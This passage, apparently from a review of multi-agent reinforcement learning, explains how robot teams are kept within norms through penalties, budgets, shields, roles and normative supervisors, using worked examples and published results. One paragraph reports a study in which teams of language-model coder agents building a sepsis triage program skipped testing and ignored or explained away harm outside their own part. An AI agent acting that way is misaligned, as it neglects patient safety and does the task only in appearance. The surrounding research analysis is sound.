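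In one test, three buildings had to limit how far their combined electricity use exceeded a cap. Two were often too cold, so cooling them less would improve comfort and save electricity. The third was often too warm. In the run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, LiRA gave the two cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387 and the warm one 0.218. Across three runs, the average comfort score improved from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510 with LiRA, and the average excess stayed just within the budget. Giving each building its own multiplier made no difference, because all three multipliers started equal and responded to the same total cost.

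LiRA also had the highest average total reward in the other three tasks, which had 4, 7 and 400 agents, but the 400-agent team exceeded one of its two budgets. The results depended on how fast the shares could change. When Cao and colleagues halved that rate in the building test, the comfort score fell to −20,670, worse than with equal shares, and the average excess rose above the budget.

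## Norms that bind a whole team

Dividing a penalty among robots works only if the designer knows what the norm requires of each robot. A speed limit obviously requires every robot to drive slowly. Each robot's duty is less obvious under "two robots may not be on the same staircase at once", which no robot can break alone, or "a medic must reach the casualty", which one robot can fulfil for the whole team.

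### Individual, joint and collective norms

| Kind of norm | Example | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual norm | Every robot must drive slowly near people | The robot that drives too fast |
| Joint norm | No two robots may be on the same staircase at once | Two robots together |
| Collective duty | A robot with a medical kit must reach the casualty before the alarm | The team, if no medic arrives |

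A program can detect a breach of an individual norm from just the state and one agent's action. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) write norms in this form in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*. Each norm has a condition, an action it obliges, permits or prohibits, and a punishment. In their example, two agents in a street come across a piece of rubbish, and a norm prohibits throwing it at the other agent. The penalty $P_i(s, a_i)$ depends only on the state and agent $i$'s own action. The staircase rule doesn't fit this form, because detecting a violation requires comparing the robots' moves.

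A collective duty is an obligation with an "or" in it. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, in *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a team that guards a harbour with a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat. If an unauthorised boat enters the restricted area, at least one of the three must intercept it:

$$O(i_{\text{drone}} \vee i_{\text{patrol}} \vee i_{\text{helicopter}})$$

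The formula is true or false of the team as a whole. It doesn't specify which of the three should go, and it is also true if all three go and leave the harbour unwatched.

### Permitted actions that add up to a violation

Each robot may enter the staircase or wait, and only one of the four combinations, both entering, breaks the norm. The designer might want to replace this joint norm with a separate list of permitted actions for each robot. The lists are safe only if every combination of permitted actions is acceptable, so one robot's list must leave out "enter". That robot then has to wait even when the other is nowhere near the stairs. (Separate task expressions had the same weakness when two robots needed to leave by different doors.)

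To use the staircase fully, a robot must know the rule, whether the stairs are empty, and what the other robot is about to do, since both could detect empty stairs and enter together. A message can supply this information, and so can a convention such as "robot 1 goes first", if both robots know it and can tell when robot 1 needs to enter.

Agents that share a collective duty need to know that the duty has arisen and who will take it on. In Gasparini and colleagues' simulation, an agent has a 15% chance at each step of noticing an unauthorised boat in its area, or 75% if it is monitoring. The duty can therefore be in force without the nearest agent knowing.

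Robots can fail to divide the duty between them even when they all know about it. If two robot medics each independently go to a casualty half the time, neither goes in 25% of cases and both go in another 25%. To reduce the chance of neither going to 1%, each would have to go 90% of the time, and both would then go in 81% of cases. The rule "the nearer medic goes" solves the problem if each medic knows where the other is.

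Language-model agents also neglect duties that belong to nobody in particular. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team of one manager and eight coders to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test data. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for two less capable ones. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore or explain away harm outside their own part of the work.

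Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Having the manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, worked better. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements was more reliable still. These agents did not learn together, and the gap was measured against a single agent's behaviour rather than full compliance. Still, the comparison suggests that a collective duty is better assigned to one agent than to all of them.

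### The blocked exit

A ranking of norms can be correct and the team can still fail to follow it. Imagine two robots working beside a fire exit, under a norm that requires the team to keep the exit clear. Because of where they stand, the exit stays blocked unless both move. If each violation costs a penalty $w$, the outcomes are:

| Robots' choice | Exit | Task reward | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
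| Both stay | blocked | 10 | $10 - w$ |
| One moves | blocked | 4 | $4 - w$ |
| Both move | clear | 6 | $6$ |

Strict priority ranks "both move" first, since it is the only choice without a violation. But suppose both robots are staying, and each considers changing only its own behaviour. If robot 1 moves, robot 2 still blocks the exit, so moving and staying violate the norm equally. Robot 1 therefore chooses by task reward, where staying earns 10 and moving earns 4. Robot 2 faces the same choice, so both staying is a Nash equilibrium even though the norm has strict priority over the task.

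A penalty doesn't help either. A robot that moves alone reduces the team's reward from $10 - w$ to $4 - w$, a loss of 6 whatever the value of $w$. Any penalty above 4 makes "both move" the best joint policy, but "both stay" remains an equilibrium. Raising the penalty further only lowers the reward for "both stay", which is already $w - 4$ below the reward for "both move". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that the gap in reward between the best joint policy and a poor equilibrium can be arbitrarily large, using a game in which an agent loses reward if it is the only one to leave the poor equilibrium.

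A collective duty that one robot can fulfil does not have this problem. If neither medic is going to the casualty, either one can end the violation alone by going, and a large enough penalty gives it a reason to go.

The size of the penalty does affect how easily the robots escape. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that robots 1 and 2 move. The expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = 10 - w - 6(p+q) + (8+w)\,pq$$

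Robot 1 gains by moving more often only if $q > 6/(8+w)$. Robot 2 must therefore already be moving more than about 33% of the time for a penalty of 10, 5.6% for a penalty of 100, and 0.6% for a penalty of 1,000. If both robots start out moving half the time, any penalty above 4 leads them to clear the exit. But if they learned the task before the designer added the norm, they may move only when they try a random action. If they move this way 5% of the time, a penalty of 100 would not lead them to clear the exit.

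This trap is less stable under strict priority than under a penalty. If robot 2 moves even occasionally, robot 1 reduces the expected number of violations by moving, and no amount of task reward can outweigh that. However, a practical lexicographic learner ignores differences smaller than its tolerance. If robot 2 moves 5% of the time and the tolerance is 0.1, robot 1 treats moving and staying as tied on the norm and stays.

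Larger teams have more difficulty. If five robots all have to move, one robot's move clears the exit only when the other four also move. If each of those four moves independently 10% of the time, all four move together once in 10,000 tries on average.

### Training that escapes the trap

The surest way to avoid this problem is to optimise the joint policy. A single learner that chooses among the four joint actions compares "both stay" with "both move" directly. Afterwards, each robot can store its own part of the policy, "move", and carry it out without communication. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

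Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, analyse the same contrast in a game without norms. Two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. If each agent starts out choosing $a$ less than a third of the time, separate gradient updates lead them to $b$, whereas a single learner over joint actions reaches $a$. Zhang and colleagues also show that when agents have only a local view, training can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, where one of them would gain by changing its policy alone.

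Centralised training isn't enough by itself. A central critic may have learned that "both move" is worth 6, but the usual update for robot 1 averages the critic's scores over what robot 2 currently does. While robot 2 stays, moving still scores worse than staying. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes this update. When agents have no conflict of interest, they all prefer the same outcome, so each can learn assuming the others will do their part in it. The method reached the best equilibrium in a range of small games and achieved higher returns than seven other algorithms across a wider set of tests. At the blocked exit, this assumption would lead each robot to move if the penalty is above 4.

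Optimistic learners reach a similar result without a central critic by giving more weight to an action's good outcomes than to its bad ones. With a penalty of 10, the best outcome of staying is 0 and the best outcome of moving is 6, so an optimistic robot moves. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the idea on a grid where two agents earn the most at one location but lose 10 if one strays. Ordinary learners tend to settle at a safer location that earns less, and optimistic updates help agents reach the better one.

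Optimism has a serious drawback for safety norms: a learner that rightly discounts bad outcomes caused by a teammate that has not yet learned its part may also discount those that happen by chance. Policy C in the three-policy example injures someone in one run out of a hundred. A learner that kept only the best result of each action would rate C at 10, however large the penalty for an injury. Optimism therefore suits norms that depend on teammates' choices better than norms about accidental harm.

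Zhang and colleagues propose another remedy, a bonus for choosing actions less predictably. The bonus is proportional to entropy, a measure of randomness. If the bonus is strong enough and the agents keep exploring, their algorithm provably approaches the best policy for reward plus bonus, up to errors from sampling and approximation. That policy differs slightly from the one the designer wants. At the blocked exit, with a penalty of 10, an entropy weight of 4.5 is enough to leave only one optimum. Each robot then moves about 91% of the time, so the exit stays blocked in about 17% of runs. The designer could then remove the bonus and continue training, because each robot now gains by moving more often.

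### Ethical embedding

When agents have their own rewards, a designer may not control how they learn and can only change what they earn. Ethical embedding is a method for finding a reward weight that makes ethical behaviour worthwhile for every agent. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, give agent $i$ three kinds of reward. $R_0^i$ is the reward for its own task, $R_N^i$ is zero or negative and punishes violations, and $R_E^i$ is zero or positive and rewards good actions that no norm requires. They define:

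- an *ethical policy* as one that does as well as possible on both $R_N^i$ and $R_E^i$, given what the other agents do;
- a *best-ethical policy* as an ethical policy that also earns the most individual reward;
- an *ethical equilibrium* as a joint policy in which every agent's policy is ethical;
- a *best-ethical equilibrium* as a joint policy in which every agent's policy is best-ethical.

A best-ethical policy puts ethics strictly before the agent's task, but it is defined "given what the other agents do", so the trap at the blocked exit is still possible. While robot 2 stays, robot 1 can't reduce the violation, so staying counts as an ethical policy, and it earns more than moving. Both robots staying would therefore be a best-ethical equilibrium, even though the exit is blocked.

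The 2023 method avoids such cases by requiring dominance. A dominant policy is the best one for an agent whatever the others do. The method applies if each agent has a policy that is dominant on the ethical objective and, among ethical policies, also dominant on the individual one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some finite weight $w_e$ then makes this joint policy a dominant equilibrium for the combined reward

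$$R_0^i + w_e\,(R_N^i + R_E^i)$$

As with penalties for a single agent, the proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite. The blocked exit doesn't meet the requirement because the best choice there depends on the other robot.

To calculate the weight, the designer does the following:

1. Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily, and find each agent's best-ethical policy with a planner that ranks ethics first. Because these policies are dominant, the arbitrary choice doesn't matter.
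2. Combine the results into a target joint policy.
3. For each agent, fix the others at the target and find the smallest weight that makes the agent follow its own part.
4. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

The last two steps assume that a weight that is sufficient when everyone else behaves ethically is also sufficient when they don't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues associate this condition with situations where a few agents can achieve the ethical aim for the whole group. In their example, several agents pass a pond where a child is drowning, and one rescuer is enough.

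They tested the method in the Ethical Gathering Game, where two agents collect apples on a small grid and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. An agent loses a point for every step it has fewer than ten apples. It gains a point for each apple it picks and loses a point for each apple it donates to a shared box. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking an apple from the box without needing it.

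Consider an agent with a surplus and no apples nearby. Donating is worth $0.7w_e - 1$ at that step and doing nothing is worth 0, so the weight must exceed about 1.43 for the donation to pay off immediately. Over a whole game with a five-apple box, the method found a minimum weight of 1.6 for the efficient agent and 2.6 for the other, and so used 2.6. Agents that learned separately with ordinary Q-learning then had these results in 50 test games per setting:

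| Capacity of donation box | Ethical weight | Games in which both survived | Inequality (Gini ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

A Gini ratio of 0 means that both agents end with the same number of apples, and 1 means that one agent has them all.

### Searching for the ethical weight

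The exact method needs a table of values for every state, which limits it to small games. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replaced both of its main calculations with deep reinforcement learning. They found no algorithm that ranks objectives for several agents, so they built one called multi-agent lexicographic PPO (MALPPO). It adds a central critic to the single-agent lexicographic version of PPO, and each agent updates its own policy with ethics ranked first. MALPPO produces a reference policy whose ethical return the final agents should match.

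A binary search then finds the weight. The designer starts with an interval from 0, which is certainly too low, to an upper limit that should be high enough. At each step, the algorithm uses MAPPO, the version of PPO for teams, to train a team with the weight at the interval's midpoint. If the team's total ethical return is close enough to the reference, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half.

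Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried this in a larger Ethical Gathering Game with five agents, more than $10^{64}$ states and a threshold of 40 apples. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. One version had two efficient agents and the other had four. Starting with an interval from 0 to 10, they narrowed the weight to within 0.16 in six rounds. With two efficient agents, the tests succeeded at 5 and 2.5 and failed at 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375, so the search selected 2.5. With four, it selected 1.71875.

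New agents then trained separately with the combined reward. The table shows how often all five survived:

| Policy | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Reference policy from MALPPO | 100% | 99% |
| Trained with the selected weight | 100% | 98% |

Efficient agents learned to donate their surplus apples, and agents took from the box only when they needed to. Weights of 5 or more reduced individual rewards for very little ethical gain. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report that designing these environments took 420 million training steps, with seven training runs for each.

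These survival rates are impressive for agents that trained separately, but the agents do not share a task reward. Each collects apples for itself, and the ethical weight has to outweigh its incentive to keep them. If all five shared one reward, every step that a weak agent spent below the threshold would already lower the strong agents' reward. The experiment therefore shows that a weight can change the behaviour of self-interested agents, which is a different problem from keeping a cooperative team within its norms.

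The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the results might suggest. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define an ethical environment as one in which *at least one* Nash equilibrium is best-ethical. Other equilibria may be unethical, and agents could learn one of those instead. The exact method limits this risk by requiring dominance, but the approximate method does not require it.

Binary search raises the weight after a failed training run, even if the run failed because it ended in a poor equilibrium and not because the weight was too small. At the blocked exit, robots that start out staying could fail every test, and the search would keep raising the weight until it reached the upper limit.

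The comparison with the reference policy also uses the sum of all agents' ethical returns, so it can miss a change in how one agent fares. In the version with four efficient agents, the inefficient one usually survived, but its individual return fell from −7.9 under the reference policy to −18.1. The efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for it. A norm meant to protect the weakest agent therefore needs a separate check on how that agent fares.

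### Planning by severity

Gasparini and colleagues address a team in the stricter sense, with one shared objective. Their harbour has five norms:

1. A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
2. If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must.
3. If the team detects an unauthorised boat, at least one agent must intercept it.
4. If nobody intercepts the boat, someone must report it to headquarters.
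5. The drone should not reveal its location.

The second and fourth norms are contrary-to-duty obligations, which are especially useful for a team. When one agent has failed, another may still help, and the norm specifies how. For example, two agents can't intercept three unauthorised boats at once, so the best plan is for one agent to intercept a boat while the other reports to headquarters.

The designer ranks the norms by severity but may leave some unranked against each other. Failing to intercept a boat and failing to report one are the worst violations, leaving the area unwatched comes next, and the other two are the least serious. One state is better than another if every norm violated only in the first is less severe than some norm violated only in the second. A state in which the drone intercepts a boat and the helicopter takes over the monitoring violates norms 1 and 5, but it still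 ranks above one in which the team reports the boat without intercepting it, which violates only norm 3.

From these comparisons, a program gives every state a rank, with 1 for the best and 15 for the worst in this example. Adding up the ranks over a run would allow many minor violations to outweigh a serious one, or the reverse. The planner instead compares how often each run visits the worst states, then the next worst, and so on:

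| Run | Ranks of its three states | Sum of ranks | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | last |
| 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | second |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | first |

The third run is the best even though it has the highest sum, because it never reaches rank 6 and reaches rank 4 only once. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner makes the same comparison using the expected number of visits to each rank.

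Because the ranks belong to states, breaking two unrelated norms at the same moment counts as worse than breaking them one after the other, as Gasparini and colleagues point out. They defend this by saying that they aim to limit harmful consequences, not to add up sanctions, but a designer who only wants fewer violations might disagree.

Each agent sees only part of the harbour, so the planner gives it a local policy based on its own observations. The planner works backwards from the last step. For each step, it tries every joint action. It then improves the agents' responses to their next observations, one agent at a time, using a sequence of linear programmes that deal with the worst ranks first. Trying every joint action would solve the blocked-exit problem if the robots had to choose at a known moment. But if each robot first had to observe that the exit was blocked, the planner would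 improve their responses separately and could stop at an equilibrium in which neither moves. Gasparini and colleagues do not guarantee that the plan is close to the best one.

The tests used two or three agents and two or three unauthorised boats over 20 steps. In the largest case, average planning time fell from 7,609 to 3,236 seconds, with no significant loss of quality, when the planner concentrated on the states likely to lead to severe violations and solved only the linear programmes that mattered most. The plans were far better than random behaviour. The planner needs to know the probabilities of all outcomes in advance. Its model contains norms but no separate task reward, so a designer would have to add the task below the lowest rank or write it as another obligation.

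### Team Morality Chains

Rosen proposes to put the norms and the task into one ranking for the whole team. A Team Morality Chain extends the single-agent chains that Rosen and colleagues introduced in MoralityGym. Each norm applies to the joint policy, regardless of the agents' individual tasks, and the task comes last. Team performance is the sum of the agents' returns, $J_1^{\text{task}} + \dots + J_N^{\text{task}}$, so with $k$ norms in order of priority, the chain compares joint policies by the list

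$$\Big(M_1(\pi),\; \dots,\; M_k(\pi),\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\text{task}}(\pi)\Big)$$

where $M_j(\pi)$ measures compliance with norm $j$. Boolean task expressions would supply the task rewards at the end of the list.

At the blocked exit, ranking the joint policy correctly classes "both move" as complying with the norm and "both stay" as violating it, whatever either robot could achieve alone. Both joint policies are best-ethical equilibria, however, because that definition evaluates each agent's policy with the others' policies held fixed. A chain can also include the staircase rule and the duty to reach a casualty, provided $M_j$ measures what the team does together, but it would not determine which medic should go.

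Rosen plans to enforce the chain with reward weights. One part of the project seeks bounds on the weights sufficient for the best deterministic joint policy to respect the ranking. Another would learn suitable weights during training, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multipliers, but would aim for strict priority rather than for meeting a violation budget.

Such bounds can guarantee which joint policy scores highest, but not that separate learners will find it. At the blocked exit, the task rewards differ by at most 6, so the worst-case formula for penalties requires a weight above 6. With a weight of 7, the team scores 6 if both robots move, 3 if both stay and −3 if only one moves. The ranking is correct, but both staying is still an equilibrium. Rosen intends to use centralised training with decentralised execution, so whether the method avoids this equilibrium will depend on how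 it uses joint information during training.

The single-agent MoralityGym benchmark and GOLeMM, the foundations of this work, are the only parts with results so far. The work on weight bounds is in progress. Team Morality Chains and a multi-agent version of MoralityGym are planned, as is the combination of all these parts, but there are no experiments on them yet.

A multi-agent MoralityGym that included situations like the blocked exit could separate errors in the weights from failures of coordination. If a single learner over joint actions complied with the norm but separate learners with the same weights did not, the designer would know to change the training method rather than the weights.

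## Dividing the work between specification and enforcement

Suppose an evacuee complains that two rescue robots blocked a staircase. The cause could be a badly chosen weight or a failure of coordination during training. It could also be a faulty sensor, a loosely worded rule or an operator who never updated the rules for this building. Keeping a team within its norms takes five jobs, and different people or programs can do each of them:

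| Job | Who or what can do it | What an outsider notices when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the norms | A regulator, an operator, an engineer, or agents that infer norms from others' behaviour | The team keeps every written rule, and people still object to what it does |
| Ranking the norms | The same people, or a fixed order among the groups they represent | The team keeps a minor rule at the cost of a major one, but only when the two conflict |
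| Detecting violations | A labelling function, a human reviewer or other agents | The log is clean, but the injuries and complaints don't match it |
| Making agents comply | Changed rewards, a learning algorithm, a shield, a supervisor or other agents | The log fills up with violations, or the team stops doing its task |
| Revising the norms | An operator or regulator with authority over them | The team obeys a rule that has lost its purpose, and staff work around it |

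The designer should check the log first. If it contains the staircase violation, the sensors worked, and the designer should examine the ranking, the penalties and the training. If it doesn't, either the labelling function missed the robots or the wording of the rule didn't cover them, perhaps because one of them was on the landing. Other symptoms are harder to trace. If robots never leave their depot, they may be following a strict ranking correctly, they may be reacting to an oversized penalty, or they may never have learned the way out. To find the cause, the designer has to change one part at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

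### Where the jobs overlap

Ideally, a regulator would write and rank the norms, and an engineer would enforce them by any suitable method. A ranking suits this arrangement, but reward weights do not, because they have to change with the task. If a regulator set the penalty for an injury at 801 points, just above the 800 needed in the three-policy example, the penalty would be too small as soon as somebody raised the reward for rescues. An inspector also cannot read the ranking off the weights, since a lower-ranked norm may need a larger penalty, as in the merchant's case.

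Faulty labels blur the line further. Suppose the labelling function misses a share $m$ of all injuries. A penalty of $w$ points then costs the team only $(1-m)w$ points per injury on average, so to rule out policy C the designer needs

$$w > \frac{800}{1-m}$$

If the labels miss half the injuries, the penalty must exceed 1,600. Violation budgets have the same weakness. A team with a budget of 0.5 blocked staircases per run can block one per run if its sensors miss half the cases. A strict priority order still works with this kind of error, because halving every count doesn't change which policy has the fewest violations.

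All three methods fail when detection errors are uneven. If no camera covers the corridor where policy C injures people, the system records no violations for C, so C ties with A on both norms and wins on task reward. Increasing the penalty would not change that. The team has learned to avoid injuring people only in view of a camera, while the regulator's norm applies everywhere. Whoever writes a norm therefore needs some control over how the system detects violations. For example, a regulator could issue the norm with a set of recorded scenes, each marked as a violation or not, that any labelling function has to classify correctly.

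### Preventing violations or putting a price on them

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from sanctions, which allow it but penalize the violator. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a traffic example in which an authority can either close a road to keep cars out or fine drivers. Reward penalties work like fines, whether an engineer sets them, a Lagrangian method adjusts them or ethical embedding builds them into the environment.

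To prevent a violation, a program has to predict what a joint action will do before the agents carry it out. This is easy for a rule that two robots must not enter the same staircase at once, and nearly impossible for "minimise collateral damage". A sanction only requires detecting the violation afterwards, which is soon enough in a simulator but too late in a real building if the robot has already injured someone.

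Prevention also removes the option of breaking a rule for a good reason. If the only way to bring out an unconscious person leads past another robot on the stairs, a program that prevents violations will hold the robots back unless the designer foresaw the case and wrote a permission for it. Under a penalty, the team can break the rule and accept the penalty, though it may do so for a trivial gain if the penalty is low. Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as backing out after blocking the stairs, still matter when violations are prevented. If a robot loses power halfway up with another already behind it, the stairs are blocked anyway, and the team has had no practice in limiting the damage.

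### Shields for a whole team

A shield checks the agents' actions before they take effect. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from one learner to several. Their central shield works as follows:

1. The designer writes the norm in temporal logic, and a program translates it into an automaton.
2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment as another automaton.
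3. A program combines the two and finds the safe region, which contains every situation from which the team can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
4. At each step, the shield passes the team's joint action on if it keeps the team inside the safe region. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible.
5. Each agent whose action the shield changed receives a small penalty, which helps it learn to avoid such actions.

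The shield has to look further ahead than the next step, because a robot that needs two metres to stop may be unable to avoid a collision once it is closer than that. The shield's model can leave out most of the environment. To prevent collisions between two robots in a corridor, it needs only the distance between them and how each pair of moves changes that distance. For a rescue mission, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building the model from low-resolution satellite images, so the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain.

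If the model accurately represents the facts relevant to the norm, the guarantee holds from the first step of training, when a learner with penalties would still be exploring. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on four small maps with pairs of agents that had individual rewards and separate targets to reach. Without a shield, raising the collision penalty didn't reliably eliminate collisions for agents that learned separately, and on two maps it made them stop pursuing their targets. A more advanced algorithm still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in its tests without a shield, but had none with the central shield. The shield also shortened the average journey on three maps, on one of them from 43 steps to 28, and lengthened it slightly on the fourth.

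But the program couldn't build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Factored shields avoid this by dividing the map into blocks, with each shield monitoring the agents inside one block. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. With four agents, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes in two navigation tasks. Without them, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, although it earned more reward in the second. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the maps by hand. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports that later work extended factored shields to dynamic ones.

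### Shields that each agent carries

Central and factored shields both need a program that receives several agents' intended actions at once. Without one, each agent needs its own list of permitted actions. Under the staircase rule, if each robot's list has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot can use the stairs.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with contracts. A contract contains one promise for each agent, written in temporal logic. If robot 2 promises always to stay off the staircase, robot 1's shield can let it enter. Before training, a program checks two things about each candidate contract:

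- the promises together imply the team's norm;
- from the start onwards, every agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises.

The agents may rely on one another's promises in a circle, because the program checks the whole contract at once. An earlier method, from *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each rely only on promises made by agents before it. Adalat and colleagues prove that a team under a certified contract never violates the norm, even if the agents don't coordinate their choices at run time. But each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it has observed. For example, a robot can use the promise "stay off the stairs while robot 1 is carrying a casualty" only if it can tell when robot 1 is carrying one.

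Many contracts may satisfy the same norm, but some are much better for the task than others. During training, the algorithm tries each certified contract for a block of episodes and increasingly selects those that yield a high team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee is never interrupted. The agents can learn the best safe joint policy only if one of the certified contracts allows it.

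The tests covered six cooperative environments. In one, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through, and the norm requires that the runner can always get back. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to allow for a teammate stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. A contract removes this risk by committing the other two to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal. In three of the six environments, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen norm. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with independent shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control.

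A central shield can also solve the blocked-exit problem, where neither robot gains by moving alone. Once the exit has to be clear, the shield replaces "both stay" with "both move", whatever each robot has learned to prefer. A contract in which both robots promise to move has the same effect. Independent shields fail here because neither robot can guarantee a clear exit by its own action.

Like strict priority, a shield of this kind can keep the robots in the depot, because it guards against every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. If the designer leaves a tiny chance of injury out of the model, the robots can work, but the guarantee no longer covers that risk.

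### Roles and missions

MOISE+MARL specifies a team's behaviour through roles. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025), in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the vocabulary from MOISE+, an existing model of organisations. The designer defines roles, such as medic or door-holder, and missions, which are sets of goals. The designer then states which roles may or must carry out which missions, and when. Three kinds of guide connect these definitions to the learning algorithm:

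- A role action guide lists the actions that fit the role, given what the agent has done and what it now observes. Its hardness, a number from 0 to 1, is the probability that the agent must choose from this list. With a hardness of 0.9, about one choice in ten is free.
- A role reward guide subtracts points for an action outside the role. Its effect shrinks as the hardness rises and disappears at 1.
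- A goal reward guide adds points when the agent's history contains a pattern that marks a goal, such as reaching a casualty and then treating them.

Hardness therefore lets the designer move gradually from penalizing violations to preventing them. Obligations and permissions differ only in the size of the bonus, which the algorithm divides by a small number $\epsilon$ for an obligatory mission and by $1 + \epsilon$ for a permitted one. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an obligation counts about a hundred times as much as a permission. An agent still misses out on a bonus if it ignores a permission, whereas in deontic logic it would lose nothing.

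Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in a predator–prey game, the cooking game Overcooked, a warehouse and a simulated defence against cyberattacks. They also tried a simpler version with roles but no explicit goals in the first three:

| Environment | Reward without roles | Reward with roles only | Reward with roles and missions | Violations without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% |
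| Overcooked | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% |
| Cyber-defence | 162.4 | not tested | 188.9 | 12.2% |

With roles and missions at a hardness of 1, violations fell to zero in every environment, as expected when agents can choose only actions that fit their roles. Most of the improvement in reward came with the missions, whose bonuses for intermediate goals work like shaping rewards. Roles alone hardly changed the reward in Overcooked.

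The designers had also written rules for every observation the agents would meet, which Soulé and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. A fire brigade could hardly write rules for everything its members might observe in a burning building. Writing the norm also includes much of the work of enforcing it, because a role is itself a list of suitable actions. Each list depends on one agent's history and observations, so a joint norm such as the staircase rule raises the same difficulty as it does with independent shields.

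MOISE+MARL also checks whether trained agents behave as the designer specified. It groups their recorded behaviour into apparent roles and goals, then compares these with the assigned ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match ranged from 0.76 in cyber-defence to 0.89 in Overcooked. This comparison could reveal when agents obey a role's rules without serving its purpose, but the user has to set the grouping method by hand.

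### Supervisors and the π-NoCCHIO architecture

A normative supervisor can apply more complex rules than a list of actions, including rules that have exceptions and rules on which stakeholders disagree. One example is the Jiminy architecture, which Alcaraz describes and then adapts. It represents each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, by a set of rules called an avatar. Before the agent acts, the avatars' arguments determine which actions it has a right to take. Alcaraz points out several drawbacks. The reasoning takes computing power at run time, anyone who can open the device can read the stakeholders' rules, and the supervisor judges actions by their expected consequences without learning from the actual ones.

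Alcaraz's own architecture, π-NoCCHIO, moves the judging into training. It has been tested only with a single agent, a simulated taxi. After each action, it goes through these steps for every norm:

1. A program turns the new state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "parking space within 40 metres".
2. Each avatar turns the facts into arguments about whether the norm applies. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop on the road, and the police avatar replies that they may not if there is parking nearby.
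3. The program works out which arguments survive. If two of them attack each other, a fixed order among the stakeholders can settle the matter.
4. If the norm still applies and the taxi hasn't complied, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

The taxi keeps one table of expected violations and another of expected reward, and it chooses actions by strict priority. After training, the operator can remove the avatars and keep the stakeholders' rules private. After an accident, an investigator can reconnect the avatars to see which norms applied. While the avatars are disconnected, nothing counts violations, so an operator who wants to know how often the taxi breaks a rule needs a separate way to count them.

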